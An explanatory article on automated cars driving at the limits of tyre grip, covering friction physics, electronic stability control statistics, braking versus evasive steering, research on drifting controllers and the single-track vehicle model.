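# Self-driving cars at the limits of handling, and when they should explore extreme manoeuvres

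## What are the limits of handling, and what does it mean for a car to explore them?

A car reaches its limits of handling when one or more of its tyres are at or near the greatest force that the road surface allows. Everyday driving stays well below that point, and doubling the steering angle roughly doubles how sharply the car turns. Near the limit this relationship no longer holds, and beyond it the car may plough straight on or spin. Drivers encounter these conditions on ice, in standing water or in a violent swerve. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a supervising driver. Engineers who build one have to decide how the car should behave in these conditions and how it should learn to handle them.

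Suppose an automated car takes a bend of 50 m radius at 50 km/h on a winter night. The asphalt is dry, and the tyres must produce a sideways force of about 0.4 times the car's weight to keep it on its path. Halfway round is black ice, a clear film that looks like damp road. The tyres can produce only about a tenth of the car's weight in sideways force there, so the car runs wide. A controller tuned on ordinary driving responds to the growing distance from its path by steering harder. This doesn't help while the front tyres are sliding, and it can throw the car sideways if the wheels are still turned when they reach dry asphalt.

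A controller that has never operated near the limit may fail when the car reaches it. But its developers cannot gain experience of the limit without sending a car there, where it is close to crashing. Simulators, small-scale cars and closed courses (sites closed to the public) make this less dangerous, though each is less realistic.

Slippery roads are common enough for the limits of handling to matter in practice. The book *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* reports crash statistics in which 27 per cent of injury crashes involving passenger cars happened on slippery roads, and ice or snow was responsible in 4.8 per cent of cases. The 27 per cent figure is only a rough upper limit on the share caused by poor grip, since a crash on a wet road can have other causes.

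### How a tyre makes force, and how it stops making more

A tyre pushes a car sideways only when it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it travels. The angle between the two is the slip angle. As Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, describe it, the sideways force passes through three regions as the slip angle grows:

- a linear rise at small angles, whose slope engineers call the cornering stiffness;
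- a peak near the friction limit;
- a decline, as the tyre begins to slide.

The limit comes from the patch of rubber that touches the road. At small slip angles, the rubber sticks to the road and bends, which produces the sideways force. As the angle grows, the rear of the patch starts to slide first, and the sliding zone spreads forward until most of the patch is sliding. The tyre is then in saturation, meaning that a larger slip angle produces no more sideways force and often produces less.

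Beyond the peak, more steering reduces the tyre's lateral force, so a controller that assumes the linear rule will add steering when it should reduce it. In the linear region, the force depends far more on the tyre's stiffness than on the road's grip, so control software may be unable to estimate the available grip even after hours of driving.

The curve for braking has the same general shape, with wheel slip in place of slip angle. Wheel slip is the fraction by which a braked wheel turns more slowly than it would if it rolled freely at the car's speed. A common formula, due to Burckhardt, is μ(s) = c₁(1 − e^(−c₂s)) − c₃s, where μ is the friction coefficient, s is the wheel slip and the three constants depend on the surface. With typical constants for dry asphalt (1.28, 23.99 and 0.52), friction peaks at a slip of about 17 per cent. With typical constants for snow (0.195, 94.1 and 0.065),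 it peaks at about 6 per cent, which leaves a brake controller much less room for error.

The height of the peak depends on the friction coefficient, μ, the ratio of the greatest tyre force along the road to the load on the tyre. It sets the top speed in a bend. A car of mass m that follows a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways force of mv²/R, and on a level road its tyres can supply at most μmg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal gives

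v = √(μgR).

The mass cancels. For R = 50 m and μ = 0.9, good dry asphalt, the maximum speed is 21.0 m/s, or 76 km/h. For μ = 0.3, between wet asphalt and hard-packed snow, it is 12.1 m/s, or 44 km/h. A car that enters the bend at 60 km/h has grip to spare at μ = 0.9. At μ = 0.3, the tightest path it can follow at that speed has a radius of about 94 m, so no controller can keep it on the 50 m bend without slowing it down first.

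The table uses the same formula with round figures from *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a hobbyist's compilation. The sliding value is the friction that remains once the tyre starts to slide.

| Surface | Peak μ | Sliding μ | Top speed in a 50 m bend (from peak μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75 | 71–76 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.50–0.70 | 0.45–0.60 | 56–67 km/h |
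| Gravel | 0.60 | 0.55 | 62 km/h |
| Hard-packed snow | 0.20 | 0.15 | 36 km/h |
| Ice | 0.10 | 0.07 | 25 km/h |

All these speeds are optimistic, because the formula assumes that every tyre reaches its peak at once and that nobody brakes. The friction coefficients also depend on the tyre as well as the road. SAFE TRUCKS (2026), a white paper on winter braking, gives measured coefficients between 0.107 and 0.112 on polished snow, close to the compilation's value for ice. Its stopping distances range from 110 m for a passenger car to 207 m for a 76-tonne lorry combination, although mass makes no difference in a formula based only on friction. The white paper attributes the difference to the limits of the braking systems and the behaviour of tyres under load.

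### Sharing the grip: friction circle, load transfer, understeer and oversteer

A tyre has one budget of grip for braking, driving and cornering together. If Fx is the force along the tyre, Fy the force across it and Fz the load on it, then

Fx² + Fy² ≤ (μFz)².

The limit on a tyre's combined braking and cornering force can be drawn as a circle of radius μFz, called the friction circle. A tyre using 60 per cent of its maximum force for braking still has 80 per cent available for cornering, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. At 90 per cent braking only 44 per cent remains, and a tyre under full braking cannot steer at all. The available cornering force falls slowly at first as braking increases, then steeply, which is why a driver who brakes as hard as possible in the middle of a bend tends to leave the road.

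The load Fz on each tyre also changes as the car moves. Braking shifts load from the rear axle to the front, and the share of the car's weight that shifts equals the deceleration (in units of g) times the height of the centre of gravity, divided by the distance between the axles. For a car with its centre of gravity 0.55 m above the road and 2.7 m between the axles, braking at 0.8 g shifts 16 per cent of the weight forward. A rear axle that carried half the weight now carries about a third, and its friction circle shrinks accordingly. Cornering similarly shifts load from the inner wheels to the outer ones. On ice, where the tyres cannot brake at much more than 0.1 g, the shift is only about 2 per cent, so a skid there is due almost entirely to the small μ rather than to load transfer.

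Which axle saturates first decides what the car does next. If the front tyres go first, the car understeers: it follows a wider path than the steering asks for, and turning the wheel further does not help. The motion is stable, though it may end in a ditch. If the rear tyres go first, the car oversteers: the tail swings out, and the car spins unless the driver or a controller steers into the slide. (Engineers also use both words for milder differences in how much steering a car needs well below the limit.)

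The sideslip angle, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it travels, is the usual measure of how far the car is sliding. It stays at a few degrees in normal driving. In a drift, the driver deliberately corners with a large sideslip angle and the rear tyres at the limit of their grip. A skilled driver can hold a drift because a car can balance in a slide, but it loses that balance as soon as the driver stops correcting.

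### What electronic stability control does, and where it stops

Most cars on sale already have a computer that helps control them near the limit of handling. Electronic stability control (ESC) compares the car's measured rotation with the rotation expected from the driver's steering, and brakes individual wheels when the two diverge. To counter a spin, it brakes the outer front wheel, which turns the nose out of the bend. If the car starts to slide straight ahead instead of turning, ESC brakes the inner rear wheel to turn the nose back in. It can also cut engine power, and drivers often do not notice it intervening. US federal rules have required ESC on all new light vehicles since the 2012 model year.

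The standard official estimates of the benefit of electronic stability control (ESC) come from Kahane (2014), *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Kahane took car models that had switched from having no ESC to having it and compared fatal crashes in the last years before the change with those in the first years after. He measured the change against crashes that ESC could have done little to prevent, such as those in which the car was hit from behind. Among passenger cars, these comparison crashes fell from 1,437 without ESC to 986 with it, while crashes that began with a rollover fell from 353 to 98, a drop of 59.5 per cent relative to the comparison crashes. By the same measure, fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those with pedestrians and cyclists, fell by 37.8 per cent for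 cars and 55.9 per cent for light trucks and vans.

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) uses these percentages to estimate how many lives ESC saved. If ESC prevents a share E of deaths, the F deaths that still occurred are the remaining share, 1 − E, so the number prevented is F × E/(1 − E). For cars in 2015, that gives 1,411 × 0.378/0.622, or about 857 lives. Including light trucks and vans, the estimate is 1,949 lives in 2015 and 7,024 over the five years. Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025) used police-reported crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 and found a 47.7 per cent lower risk, with ESC, of a single-vehicle crash that begins with a rollover.

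*The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2023) challenges these numbers. It looked at national trends from 1991 to 2021 instead of matched models, and found that the relevant crashes were already falling before ESC arrived and fell more slowly afterwards. It put the effect on rollovers at two-thirds of earlier estimates at most, and detected none on single-vehicle crashes, the category from which NHTSA counts its saved lives. Comparing a model with its predecessor removes most differences between cars, but not differences between buyers or the effect of drivers going faster because the car feels secure. National trends include those effects, but they also include everything else that changed on American roads in thirty years, which makes a real effect of ESC easy to miss. The reduction in rollovers looks solid, but the figure of 7,024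 is only as reliable as the percentages used to calculate it.

Ilie and colleagues point out that ESC was designed to keep a car in the region where its tyres respond linearly, by suppressing the onset of saturation. Recovering a car that has already lost control, by returning it to stable driving on its path, is a different problem. Braking a wheel uses some of the grip within its friction circle, and a saturated tyre has none to spare. Damping the car's rotation also doesn't return it to its lane. An expert driver in a slide controls rotation with both throttle and steering. More drive at the rear tyres leaves less grip to hold the tail, so the car rotates further, while steering into the slide counters the rotation. Production ESC does not attempt to combine throttle and steering in this way.

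### Learning by trial and error

Many researchers now use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach a computer that skill. RL trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Many times a second, it takes in the car's speed, rotation, sideslip and position in the lane, and outputs a steering angle and a target speed. A simulator computes what the car does next, and a program written by the researchers awards points, called the reward. After a batch of driving, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more points than expected become more likely.

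Ilie and colleagues trained a racing policy in simulation by rewarding progress along a track and penalising leaving it. They prescribed neither a racing line nor a driving style, but the policy learned to drift through corners because that was the fastest way round. Training took 120 million steps of a hundredth of a second each, or about 333 hours of simulated driving.

All of this requires exploration, which means taking actions whose outcome is uncertain in order to learn from them. Training that always repeated the current best guess would never reveal that a slide can be quicker. The researchers made the car explore by adding random noise to its commands. Each command ran from −1 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise fell from about 0.37 to 0.05 as the policy improved. When they moved the finished racing policy to the recovery task, they raised it to about 0.61 so that the car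 would try new behaviour instead of repeating its racing. Mistakes did no damage because the car was simulated. When it left the track, the program put it back at a standstill somewhere along the centreline and began again.

### Three activities under one name

People who ask whether self-driving cars should explore extreme manoeuvres may have any of three activities in mind, and the answer differs for each.

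Trial and error in training is exploration in the sense just described, because it produces a better policy for later use even though any single attempt may fail. Failures in simulation put nobody at risk, but on a physical car, the same noise that helps a policy discover drifting can send the car into a wall, so developers have to limit what the policy may try. After training, they can switch the noise off, and the policy can drive at the limit without exploring.

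Probing the road has the much smaller aim of finding the present μ. A tyre in its linear region reveals little about its peak, so the direct way to measure grip is to use a good deal of it, for instance by braking hard for a moment. Bends and other traffic usually rule that out on a real road. Indirect methods are limited too. Hjort, Bruzelius and Kharrazi, in *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values*, note that data on available friction under natural conditions are sparse, which limits any estimator that has to learn from data. They propose converting the readings of standard road-monitoring equipment into the friction that a particular car tyre would experience. Vinnova's *tyre road friction correlation to enable autonomous driving*, a summary of a Swedish research project, reports extensive tests of the idea on ice and snow with a dedicated friction meter, and conversions for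 different types of winter tyre. With this approach, a measuring vehicle probes the road so that the passenger car doesn't have to.

In an emergency, a car uses a rare manoeuvre to avoid or soften an imminent collision, not to learn from it. Similarly, a surgeon who performs a rare operation to save a patient is not running a trial, even if the result is uncertain. Stanford's *Vehicle Dynamics and Control At The Limits of Handling*, the page of a laboratory that tests automated cars on a racetrack, argues that engineers should design cars to use all the friction available, as racing drivers do, so that a car in danger can take "any action allowable under the laws of physics". Whether the car should brake or steer depends on speed and distance, but engineers should find out whether it can perform the manoeuvre before an emergency occurs.

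These activities support one another. Training gives a car the skill to swerve in an emergency, and a friction estimate lets the controller calculate how hard the car can swerve. But each activity needs its own justification. Even if a car should be able to slide around an obstacle, that does not justify practising slides with passengers aboard.

### Edge cases that practice at the limit does not reach

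Developers use the term "edge cases" for rare situations outside a system's usual experience. The bend with black ice is an edge case of handling, because even if the car has accurately computed its position and the correct path, its tyres cannot keep it on that path by the usual means. In an edge case of perception or prediction, the tyres have plenty of grip, but the system misinterprets what is in front of the car or wrongly predicts what another road user will do.

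Many of the publicised troubles of robotaxis in 2026 look like problems of perception or judgement. As Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, spread to 15 American cities, its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that in May the company suspended service in six cities after cars drove onto flooded roads, and paused motorway trips while it improved how its cars handle construction zones. Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* describes two clips from a storm in Austin. In one, a Waymo car blocked a lane rather than cross a small puddle, and in the other, at least two drove into a flooded stretch and stopped in the water. Practice at drifting would not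 have taught these cars to judge the depth of water.

Winter service brings both kinds of problem. Waymo announced in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that it was preparing its system for snowier weather, and its cars spent the following winter on slushy streets in six locations. Yet most of the adjustments that Hunt lists in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) concern battery charging in the cold, street closures, and where to let passengers out beside a snowbank, rather than handling.

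The record of ESC roughly indicates which crashes better handling can prevent. Kahane found large reductions in crashes that tend to begin with a loss of control, a smaller one (16.1 per cent) in multi-vehicle crashes where the driver was at fault, and no statistically significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. In most of those collisions, the driver had not lost control of the car beforehand. An automated car could do more than ESC because it can make a swerve that the driver never attempted, but only if it has detected the pedestrian. Control researchers commonly assume that it has. Ilie and colleagues, for example, assume that the state of the car is known and leave perception and planning outside their scope.

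Flooding can cause perception and handling problems at once. A car may fail to recognise deep water and enter it fast enough for the tyres to ride up on the surface. Slowing down beforehand would be the better remedy for both problems.

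## When can steering or sliding avoid a crash that braking cannot?

Braking and swerving draw on the same grip, but the room they need grows with speed at different rates. A car braking at the limit slows down at μg, so from a speed v it travels

v²/(2μg)

before it stops. A car swerving at the limit accelerates sideways at μg instead. In t seconds it moves ½μgt² to the side, so moving over by a distance y takes √(2y/(μg)) seconds. During that time it travels about

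v√(2y/(μg))

along the road. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance but only doubles the swerving distance. Braking therefore needs less road at low speeds and swerving needs less at high speeds. The two distances are equal at

v = 2√(2yμg).

For a sideways move of y = 2 m, a little more than the width of a car, steering needs less distance than stopping once the car exceeds about 43 km/h on dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) or 25 km/h at μ = 0.3. At 100 km/h on the dry road, the car needs about 44 m to stop and 19 m to move aside. If its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead, it cannot stop in time but may be able to steer around it.

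The speed above which a car needs less distance to swerve than to stop is lower on a slippery road, because stopping distance is proportional to 1/μ and swerving distance to 1/√μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With a third of the grip, a car travelling at the same speed needs three times the distance to stop but only about 1.7 times the distance to swerve.

If the obstacle is a slower vehicle moving at a steady speed in the same direction, v in these formulas is the closing speed, because the car behind only has to slow to that vehicle's speed. A car doing 110 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h is closing at 30 km/h, so on a dry road it needs a smaller gap to brake than to swerve.

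### What the simple comparison leaves out

Reaction time adds the same distance to both manoeuvres, so it does not change the crossover speed. Steering is delayed further because the steering motor turns the wheels at a limited rate, and because the rear tyres make little sideways force until the car has started to rotate. The car's yaw inertia (its resistance to being turned) delays that rotation. If steering takes Δ seconds longer than braking to reach full force, the crossover speed rises by 2μgΔ. An illustrative extra delay of 0.2 s raises it by 13 km/h on dry asphalt and by 4 km/h at μ = 0.3.

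*Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) accounts for how fast the front wheels can be steered when it calculates whether a swerve can still succeed. It assumes that the steering angle increases at its maximum rate until it reaches the largest angle that the speed and friction allow, and then stays there. When the obstacle is very close, the car has to get clear while the steering angle is still increasing, before it reaches its full cornering force.

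The car also has to straighten up again. If it uses all its grip to move over by 2 m on dry asphalt, it is still travelling sideways at 5.9 m/s as it passes the obstacle, and it needs another 2 m to stop moving sideways. On a two-lane road, that may put it in front of oncoming traffic or over the far edge. To finish exactly 2 m over and parallel to the road, its tyres must push it one way for half the time and the other way for the other half. This takes √2 times as long as the simple swerve and raises the crossover speed to 4√(yμg), which is 61 km/h at μ = 0.9 and 35 km/h at μ = 0.3. Including the 0.2 s delay raises these speeds to 73 and 39 km/h.

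The distances in the table assume no delay. A real swerve usually needs a distance between those in the last two columns, because the car can partly straighten beside or beyond the obstacle if there is space.

| Surface and speed | Stop | Move over 2 m | Move over 2 m and straighten up |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.9, 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| μ = 0.9, 50 km/h | 11 m | 9 m | 13 m |
| μ = 0.9, 100 km/h | 44 m | 19 m | 26 m |
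| μ = 0.3, 30 km/h | 12 m | 10 m | 14 m |
| μ = 0.3, 50 km/h | 33 m | 16 m | 23 m |
| μ = 0.3, 100 km/h | 131 m | 32 m | 46 m |

In town on a dry road, then, braking is usually the better choice even if the next lane is clear. Braking also makes a crash less severe when it can't prevent one. At 100 km/h with 30 m to go, a car that brakes fully still hits the obstacle, but at 56 km/h and with less than a third of its original energy. If it swerves without braking and doesn't clear the obstacle, it hits at nearly full speed.

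A car can brake and steer at the same time. At 100 km/h on dry asphalt, a car that only steers needs 18.7 m to move over by 2 m. If it brakes with 60 per cent of its grip and corners with the 80 per cent that the friction circle leaves, it needs 19.4 m but also slows by 14 km/h. Steering alone is therefore hard to justify unless the extra 0.7 m matters.

Simulations have shown an advantage in combining braking with steering. In *Automatic Emergency Collision Avoidance Control Strategy Based on Risk Assessment*, Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2019) calculated the critical distances for avoiding a collision by braking and by changing lane, and built a controller that assesses the risk and does either or both. In a simulated car-following case where full braking alone ended in a collision, their controller avoided it by braking and changing lane. The algorithm in *Multi-level decision framework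 collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023), also tested in simulation, combines emergency steering with emergency braking on the grounds that treating them as separate actions can make the car unstable.

### A truck across a T-junction

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026), a manuscript under journal review, contains the most detailed comparison of braking with evasive steering. A minimum risk manoeuvre is what an automated car does to limit harm when a hazard arises, often a controlled stop. The paper studies an evasive version that may use professional drivers' aggressive techniques. In its scenario, a large truck pulls out at a suburban T-junction and blocks the main road in front of the car.

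They derive their test scenarios from a hazard analysis instead of picking them by hand:

1. They list the hazardous situations and grade the possible losses on seven levels, from a dissatisfied customer to a death. Injury and death count as irreversible.
2. They examine how the evasive manoeuvre could itself be unsafe. The car might fail to swerve when the truck blocks the road, or swerve when there is no hazard. It might also swerve too late, or end the manoeuvre before it has cleared the truck.
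3. They draw a diagram of six states that runs from normal driving through a detected hazard and an imminent collision, and then either to recovery or to a failed manoeuvre and the response after a crash. Each arrow between states is something to test, including the arrow from a swerve to a failure.
4. They choose ranges for speed, friction, the width of the gap and time to collision (TTC), the seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They divide these ranges into a grid and simulate points on it.

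In each simulation, a planner builds a tree of possible trajectories from the car's position. Some branches lead past the truck, and others lead to a stop or the gentlest available impact. The planner chooses a branch past the truck if one is feasible.

The main results come from 1,165 of the 1,880 simulations, all on a dry road with μ = 1.0. Steering strategies avoided the collision in 81 per cent of them and emergency braking in 45 per cent. The mean residual impact speed was 18.9 km/h with braking and 9.0 km/h with the best steering strategy. If that mean counts every avoided crash as an impact at zero, much of the difference comes from crashes that steering avoided and braking did not. The remaining crashes would then have averaged about 47 km/h with steering and 34 km/h with braking, as expected if steering fails only in the hardest cases.

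At a TTC of 0.7 s or less, no strategy avoided more than 27 per cent of collisions, while above 1.3 s steering avoided all of them. On slippery roads, with the TTC fixed at 1.0 s, Arab and colleagues found avoidance impossible at every speed from 30 to 72 km/h once μ fell below 0.3. This does not rule out evasion on snow at longer TTCs. The result agrees with the simple formulas, by which a car at μ = 0.3 can move sideways by at most 1.5 m in one second and needs a TTC of 1.4 s to stop even from 30 km/h.

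They also looked for cases in which the car could not avoid the truck but could hit it less hard. They found only 22 in 1,165 simulations (1.9 per cent). The car nearly always either avoided the truck or hit it hard, because stopping and getting past are about equally difficult at this junction. The result could be different with another layout.

The size of steering's advantage is less certain than the headline gap of 36 percentage points suggests. Arab and colleagues report avoidance rates for three bands of TTC, and weighting those rates by the number of simulations in each band gives averages of about 70 per cent for steering and 50 per cent for braking, a gap of 20 points. They also write that braking alone avoids no crashes above about 56 km/h, but their table gives it 18 per cent between 57 and 72 km/h. Every point on the grid also counts equally, however rarely it would occur in traffic,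 so neither pair of figures estimates the share of real crashes that an evasive car would avoid. These problems don't change the direction of the result, which the derivation also predicts.

The claim of 100 per cent coverage needs similar care. Arab and colleagues report that their framework covers every hazard, every unsafe action and the whole parameter space, and that traditional methods cover at most 1 per cent of that space. They acknowledge that the figure is true "by construction" for hazards and unsafe actions, because they generated the tests from their own lists. For the parameter space, 100 per cent means all 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision that they considered feasible, out of 1,978 on the grid.

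The truck always moved at 10 km/h. They varied friction only with either the TTC or the car's speed held fixed, and used only eight simulations to test the width of the gap. The levels they list for speed, TTC, friction and width combine into 39,560 scenarios, and 1,880 simulations could cover fewer than 5 per cent of them. The simulated car's sensors also always located the truck correctly. A dense grid is still useful, because a coarse trial with 25 simulations misplaced the critical TTC by up to half a second. But the 100 per cent score measures how thoroughly they searched a space they had defined themselves, so a hazard missing from their lists would not lower it.

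### An emergency lane change with no path to follow

A simulated trajectory is of little use in an emergency unless the car can compute it in time. Many controllers for driving at the limit use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory with a model of the vehicle and carries out only the first step. MPC usually follows a path planned by another program. In an emergency, that path may be impossible to drive or may not exist.

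Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Envelope MPC*, dispensed with the path. Their controller receives a description of the drivable area as a chain of overlapping blocks, and chooses its own line and speed inside it. For each block j they define a function gⱼ that is zero or negative when the car is inside, so the car is on drivable ground if the smallest of these values is at most zero. The optimiser cannot handle a minimum directly, since it switches abruptly from one block to the next. They replace it with the smooth approximation

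(1/ρ) ln Σ exp(ρgⱼ), with ρ negative.

The smooth version lies slightly below the true minimum and would let the car stray a little over the edge of the road, so an added margin brings the permitted area back inside. Earlier controllers of this type needed advance information about which block the car would occupy at each future moment, so they often assumed a constant speed. With the smooth version, the controller can plan braking and steering in one calculation.

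The simulated emergency takes place on a curved motorway. The car is travelling at 35 m/s (126 km/h) when a stationary vehicle appears 35 m ahead, one second away. At μ = 0.9, stopping would take 69 m, so a car that only braked would hit the obstacle at about 89 km/h. The controller instead steered hard, with the steering first peaking at about half a second, and moved the car into the next lane without a collision. It then steered the other way to keep the car in that lane. At around two seconds it also eased off the brakes, although it was set to slow to 20 m/s, because straightening the car required the tyres' grip.

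Yu and colleagues tested the lane change only in simulation, although their summary of it refers to "experimental results". In their physical tests, a modified Lexus LC 500 lapped an oval at up to 10.57 m/s² of total acceleration, slightly more than 1 g, and drove 921 m of the Thunderhill West racetrack in California at up to 128 km/h. An off-road vehicle also followed a winding trail. None of these runs used a precomputed path, so they are good evidence that a real car can plan its path while driving at the limits of handling.

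The controller did not always compute a new plan in time. In the two racing tests, which used a laptop running on battery power, 64 of 1,158 optimisations reached the cut-off of a tenth of a second, and the car continued with its previous plan. At 35 m/s, a car travels 3.5 m in that time, a tenth of the distance to the obstacle in the simulated emergency. The controller also assumed perfect knowledge of its surroundings, which is nearly true on a racetrack.

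Engineers call the sudden appearance of a static obstacle the moose test. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested automated avoidance of such obstacles in real-life experiments. They say earlier work had not achieved this in real time because model predictive control (MPC) requires so much computation.

There is fairly strong evidence that steering at the limit can avoid crashes that braking cannot. This follows from elementary mechanics, several independent simulations support it, and tests on real cars have demonstrated the necessary control. None of these studies measured how often an automated car in traffic would detect the obstacle early enough and find the next lane empty.

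### Whether sliding adds anything

Goh, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the stable handling limits*, argue that cars that could reliably go past the handling limit and slide on purpose would have more manoeuvres available in an emergency and so be safer overall.

Sliding is a poor way to get round an obstacle on a straight road. Whichever way the car is pointing, the road can push it with a force of at most μ times its weight. A slide therefore cannot move the centre of gravity sideways farther than ½μgt² in time t, and sliding tyres generally supply less than their peak force. A sliding car also takes up more of the road. At a sideslip angle of 30 degrees, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide sweeps a strip 3.8 m wide, which is wider than a typical lane.

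A slide lets the car rotate quickly, which helps when it has to turn through a large angle, as at a junction, or when it matters which end of the car takes the impact. Ordinary stability systems keep the car well short of the point where all four tyres reach peak grip, and sliding could recover some of that lost performance.

Stano, Tavernini and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Active Safety Through Integrated Autonomous Drifting and Direct Yaw Moment Control*, pursue this last possibility. They point out that today's stability systems keep a car within what an average driver can manage, a limit that an automated driver may not need. In their scenario, two cars are about to collide at a four-way intersection, and one can avoid the crash only by turning more tightly than a conventional stability system allows. Their controller is given a path to follow and makes the car drift only if that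 helps it stay on the path.

In simulation, a controller that was allowed to let the car slide brought what Stano and colleagues call significant safety improvements over a path-following controller paired with a conventional stability system. They had checked the simulated car against measurements from a physical one, but no physical car performed the manoeuvre. The controller was given its path and target speed, so the study does not show that a car could have found the escape route by itself. Some of the benefit may also have come from the way the new controller coordinated steering with the distribution of braking between the wheels, since the other system left wheel-by-wheel braking to a separate set of rules.

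Ilie and colleagues describe 2023 work by Li, Zhang and Lin in which a real car made a drifting U-turn to avoid a head-on collision with an obstacle, in conditions where both automatic emergency braking and automatic emergency steering failed. The trajectory took so much computing that the researchers had to plan it offline, which a car that meets an unexpected obstacle cannot do. Toyota Research Institute and Stanford have also shown an automated car drifting around obstacles on video, according to Wevolver's *Researchers program an autonomous vehicle to drift around obstacles*. The control is impressive, but demonstrating a safety benefit would require testing the same car on the same obstacles without letting it slide.

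Arab and colleagues compared drifting with dodging while the tyres still grip, and found almost no difference in simulation. Dodging and drifting both avoided 81 per cent of collisions, with mean impact speeds of 9.3 and 9.0 km/h respectively. In the few simulations with a narrow gap, both failed to avoid a truck every time, although Arab and colleagues describe drifting as able to succeed in tighter spaces. The main comparison covered only dry asphalt, so it doesn't show whether sliding would help more on snow or gravel.

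If a crash is certain, Guan, Zhou and colleagues propose in *Trajectory Planning and Control for Drifting Turn-Around Maneuvers in Unavoidable Collisions*, the car could slide to spin itself round so that its rear end absorbs the impact. Their design needs steering on all four wheels, separate control of the torque at each one, and information about the scene from roadside equipment. Few cars on the road have the hardware. The design includes a way to abandon the manoeuvre safely, but they, too, have validated it only in simulation. A turn-around also sweeps the car across a wide strip of road, which is a serious drawback if anyone else is there.

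There is only weak evidence that sliding a car beyond its tyres' limit of grip avoids more crashes than steering at that limit. A convincing test would give two controllers the same car, brakes and warning, but let only one push the tyres past their peak grip. It would also need to include the junctions and loose surfaces where sliding could help most.

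## How does a computer control a car that is sliding?

A car's controller may start a slide as a planned manoeuvre, or the car may hit black ice. Either way, the computer has to predict how the car will respond to steering and throttle once the rear tyres reach the limit of their grip. Most controllers that researchers have built for this start from the same small set of equations.

### The single-track model

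The single-track model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, like a bicycle that cannot lean. Three numbers describe its motion: the speed V, the sideslip angle β, and the yaw rate r, which is how fast the body rotates. The computer has two inputs, the steering angle δ and the drive force at the rear wheels, Fxr. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, give the following equations for a sports car driven by its rear wheels, shown here without the terms for individual wheels:

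dV/dt = [Fxr cos β + Fyr sin β − Fyf sin(δ − β)] / m

dβ/dt = [Fyf cos(δ − β) + Fyr cos β − Fxr sin β] / (mV) − r

dr/dt = (a Fyf cos δ − b Fyr) / Iz

Fyf and Fyr are the sideways forces of the front and rear tyres, a and b are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, m is the mass and Iz is the yaw inertia. Angles and rotation are positive to the left. The first equation adds up the forces along the direction of travel, which change the speed. The second adds up the forces across it, which bend the path, and subtracts the body's rate of rotation. In the third, the front tyres turn the nose into the bend and the rear tyres resist, so the car's rotation speeds up or slows down depending on which pair produces more torque.

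The sideways forces depend on the slip angles, which follow from the motion:

αf = arctan[(V sin β + a r)/(V cos β)] − δ

αr = arctan[(V sin β − b r)/(V cos β)]

A tyre model then converts slip angles into forces. A common choice is the Fiala model, which Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, combine with the friction circle. They first work out how much sideways force a tyre has left after braking or driving:

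F̄ = √((μFz)² − Fx²)

With C as the cornering stiffness and h = C|tan α|/(3F̄), the size of the sideways force is

F̄[1 − (1 − h)³] while h is below 1, and F̄ from there on.

The slope of this curve falls smoothly to zero at h = 1, where the whole contact patch slides. For a tyre whose stiffness is 17 times its load per radian, this happens at a slip angle of 9.0 degrees when μ = 0.9. If the tyre also uses 60 per cent of its grip to drive the car, this happens at 7.2 degrees.

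In the Fiala model, tyre force stays constant after its peak, but a real tyre's force often declines. Werner and colleagues replaced the Fiala model with a Pacejka model, a formula with more adjustable constants, because the Pacejka model matched their car better.

### Why a drift will not hold itself

The phase plane plots sideslip against yaw rate for a fixed speed and fixed controls. Each point is a state of the car, and the equations give the direction in which the state moves next. At an equilibrium, the state does not change.

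Ordinary driving has a stable equilibrium. If a gust pushes the tail out, the rear slip angle grows, the rear tyres push back harder and the disturbance dies away. Two more equilibria usually exist at large sideslip angles, one for drifting left and one for drifting right. Turning the steering wheel moves the stable equilibrium towards one of them. Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting*, found that this drift equilibrium disappears beyond a critical steering angle.

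A worked example shows what a drift equilibrium looks like. Take a left-hand bend of 20 m radius, μ = 0.9, a sideslip angle of 30 degrees and a car with its centre of gravity 1.35 m from each axle. Setting all three rates of change to zero, and ignoring drag and load transfer, gives the following:

- The speed is 46 km/h, slightly below the 48 km/h at which a car could grip its way round.
- The front wheels point 22 degrees to the right, against the bend. This is countersteer.
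- The rear tyres use 60 per cent of their grip to drive the car and 80 per cent to corner, which puts them exactly on the friction circle. Their surface moves about half as fast again as it would if they rolled freely.
- The front tyres use 86 per cent of their grip, so they still have some in reserve.

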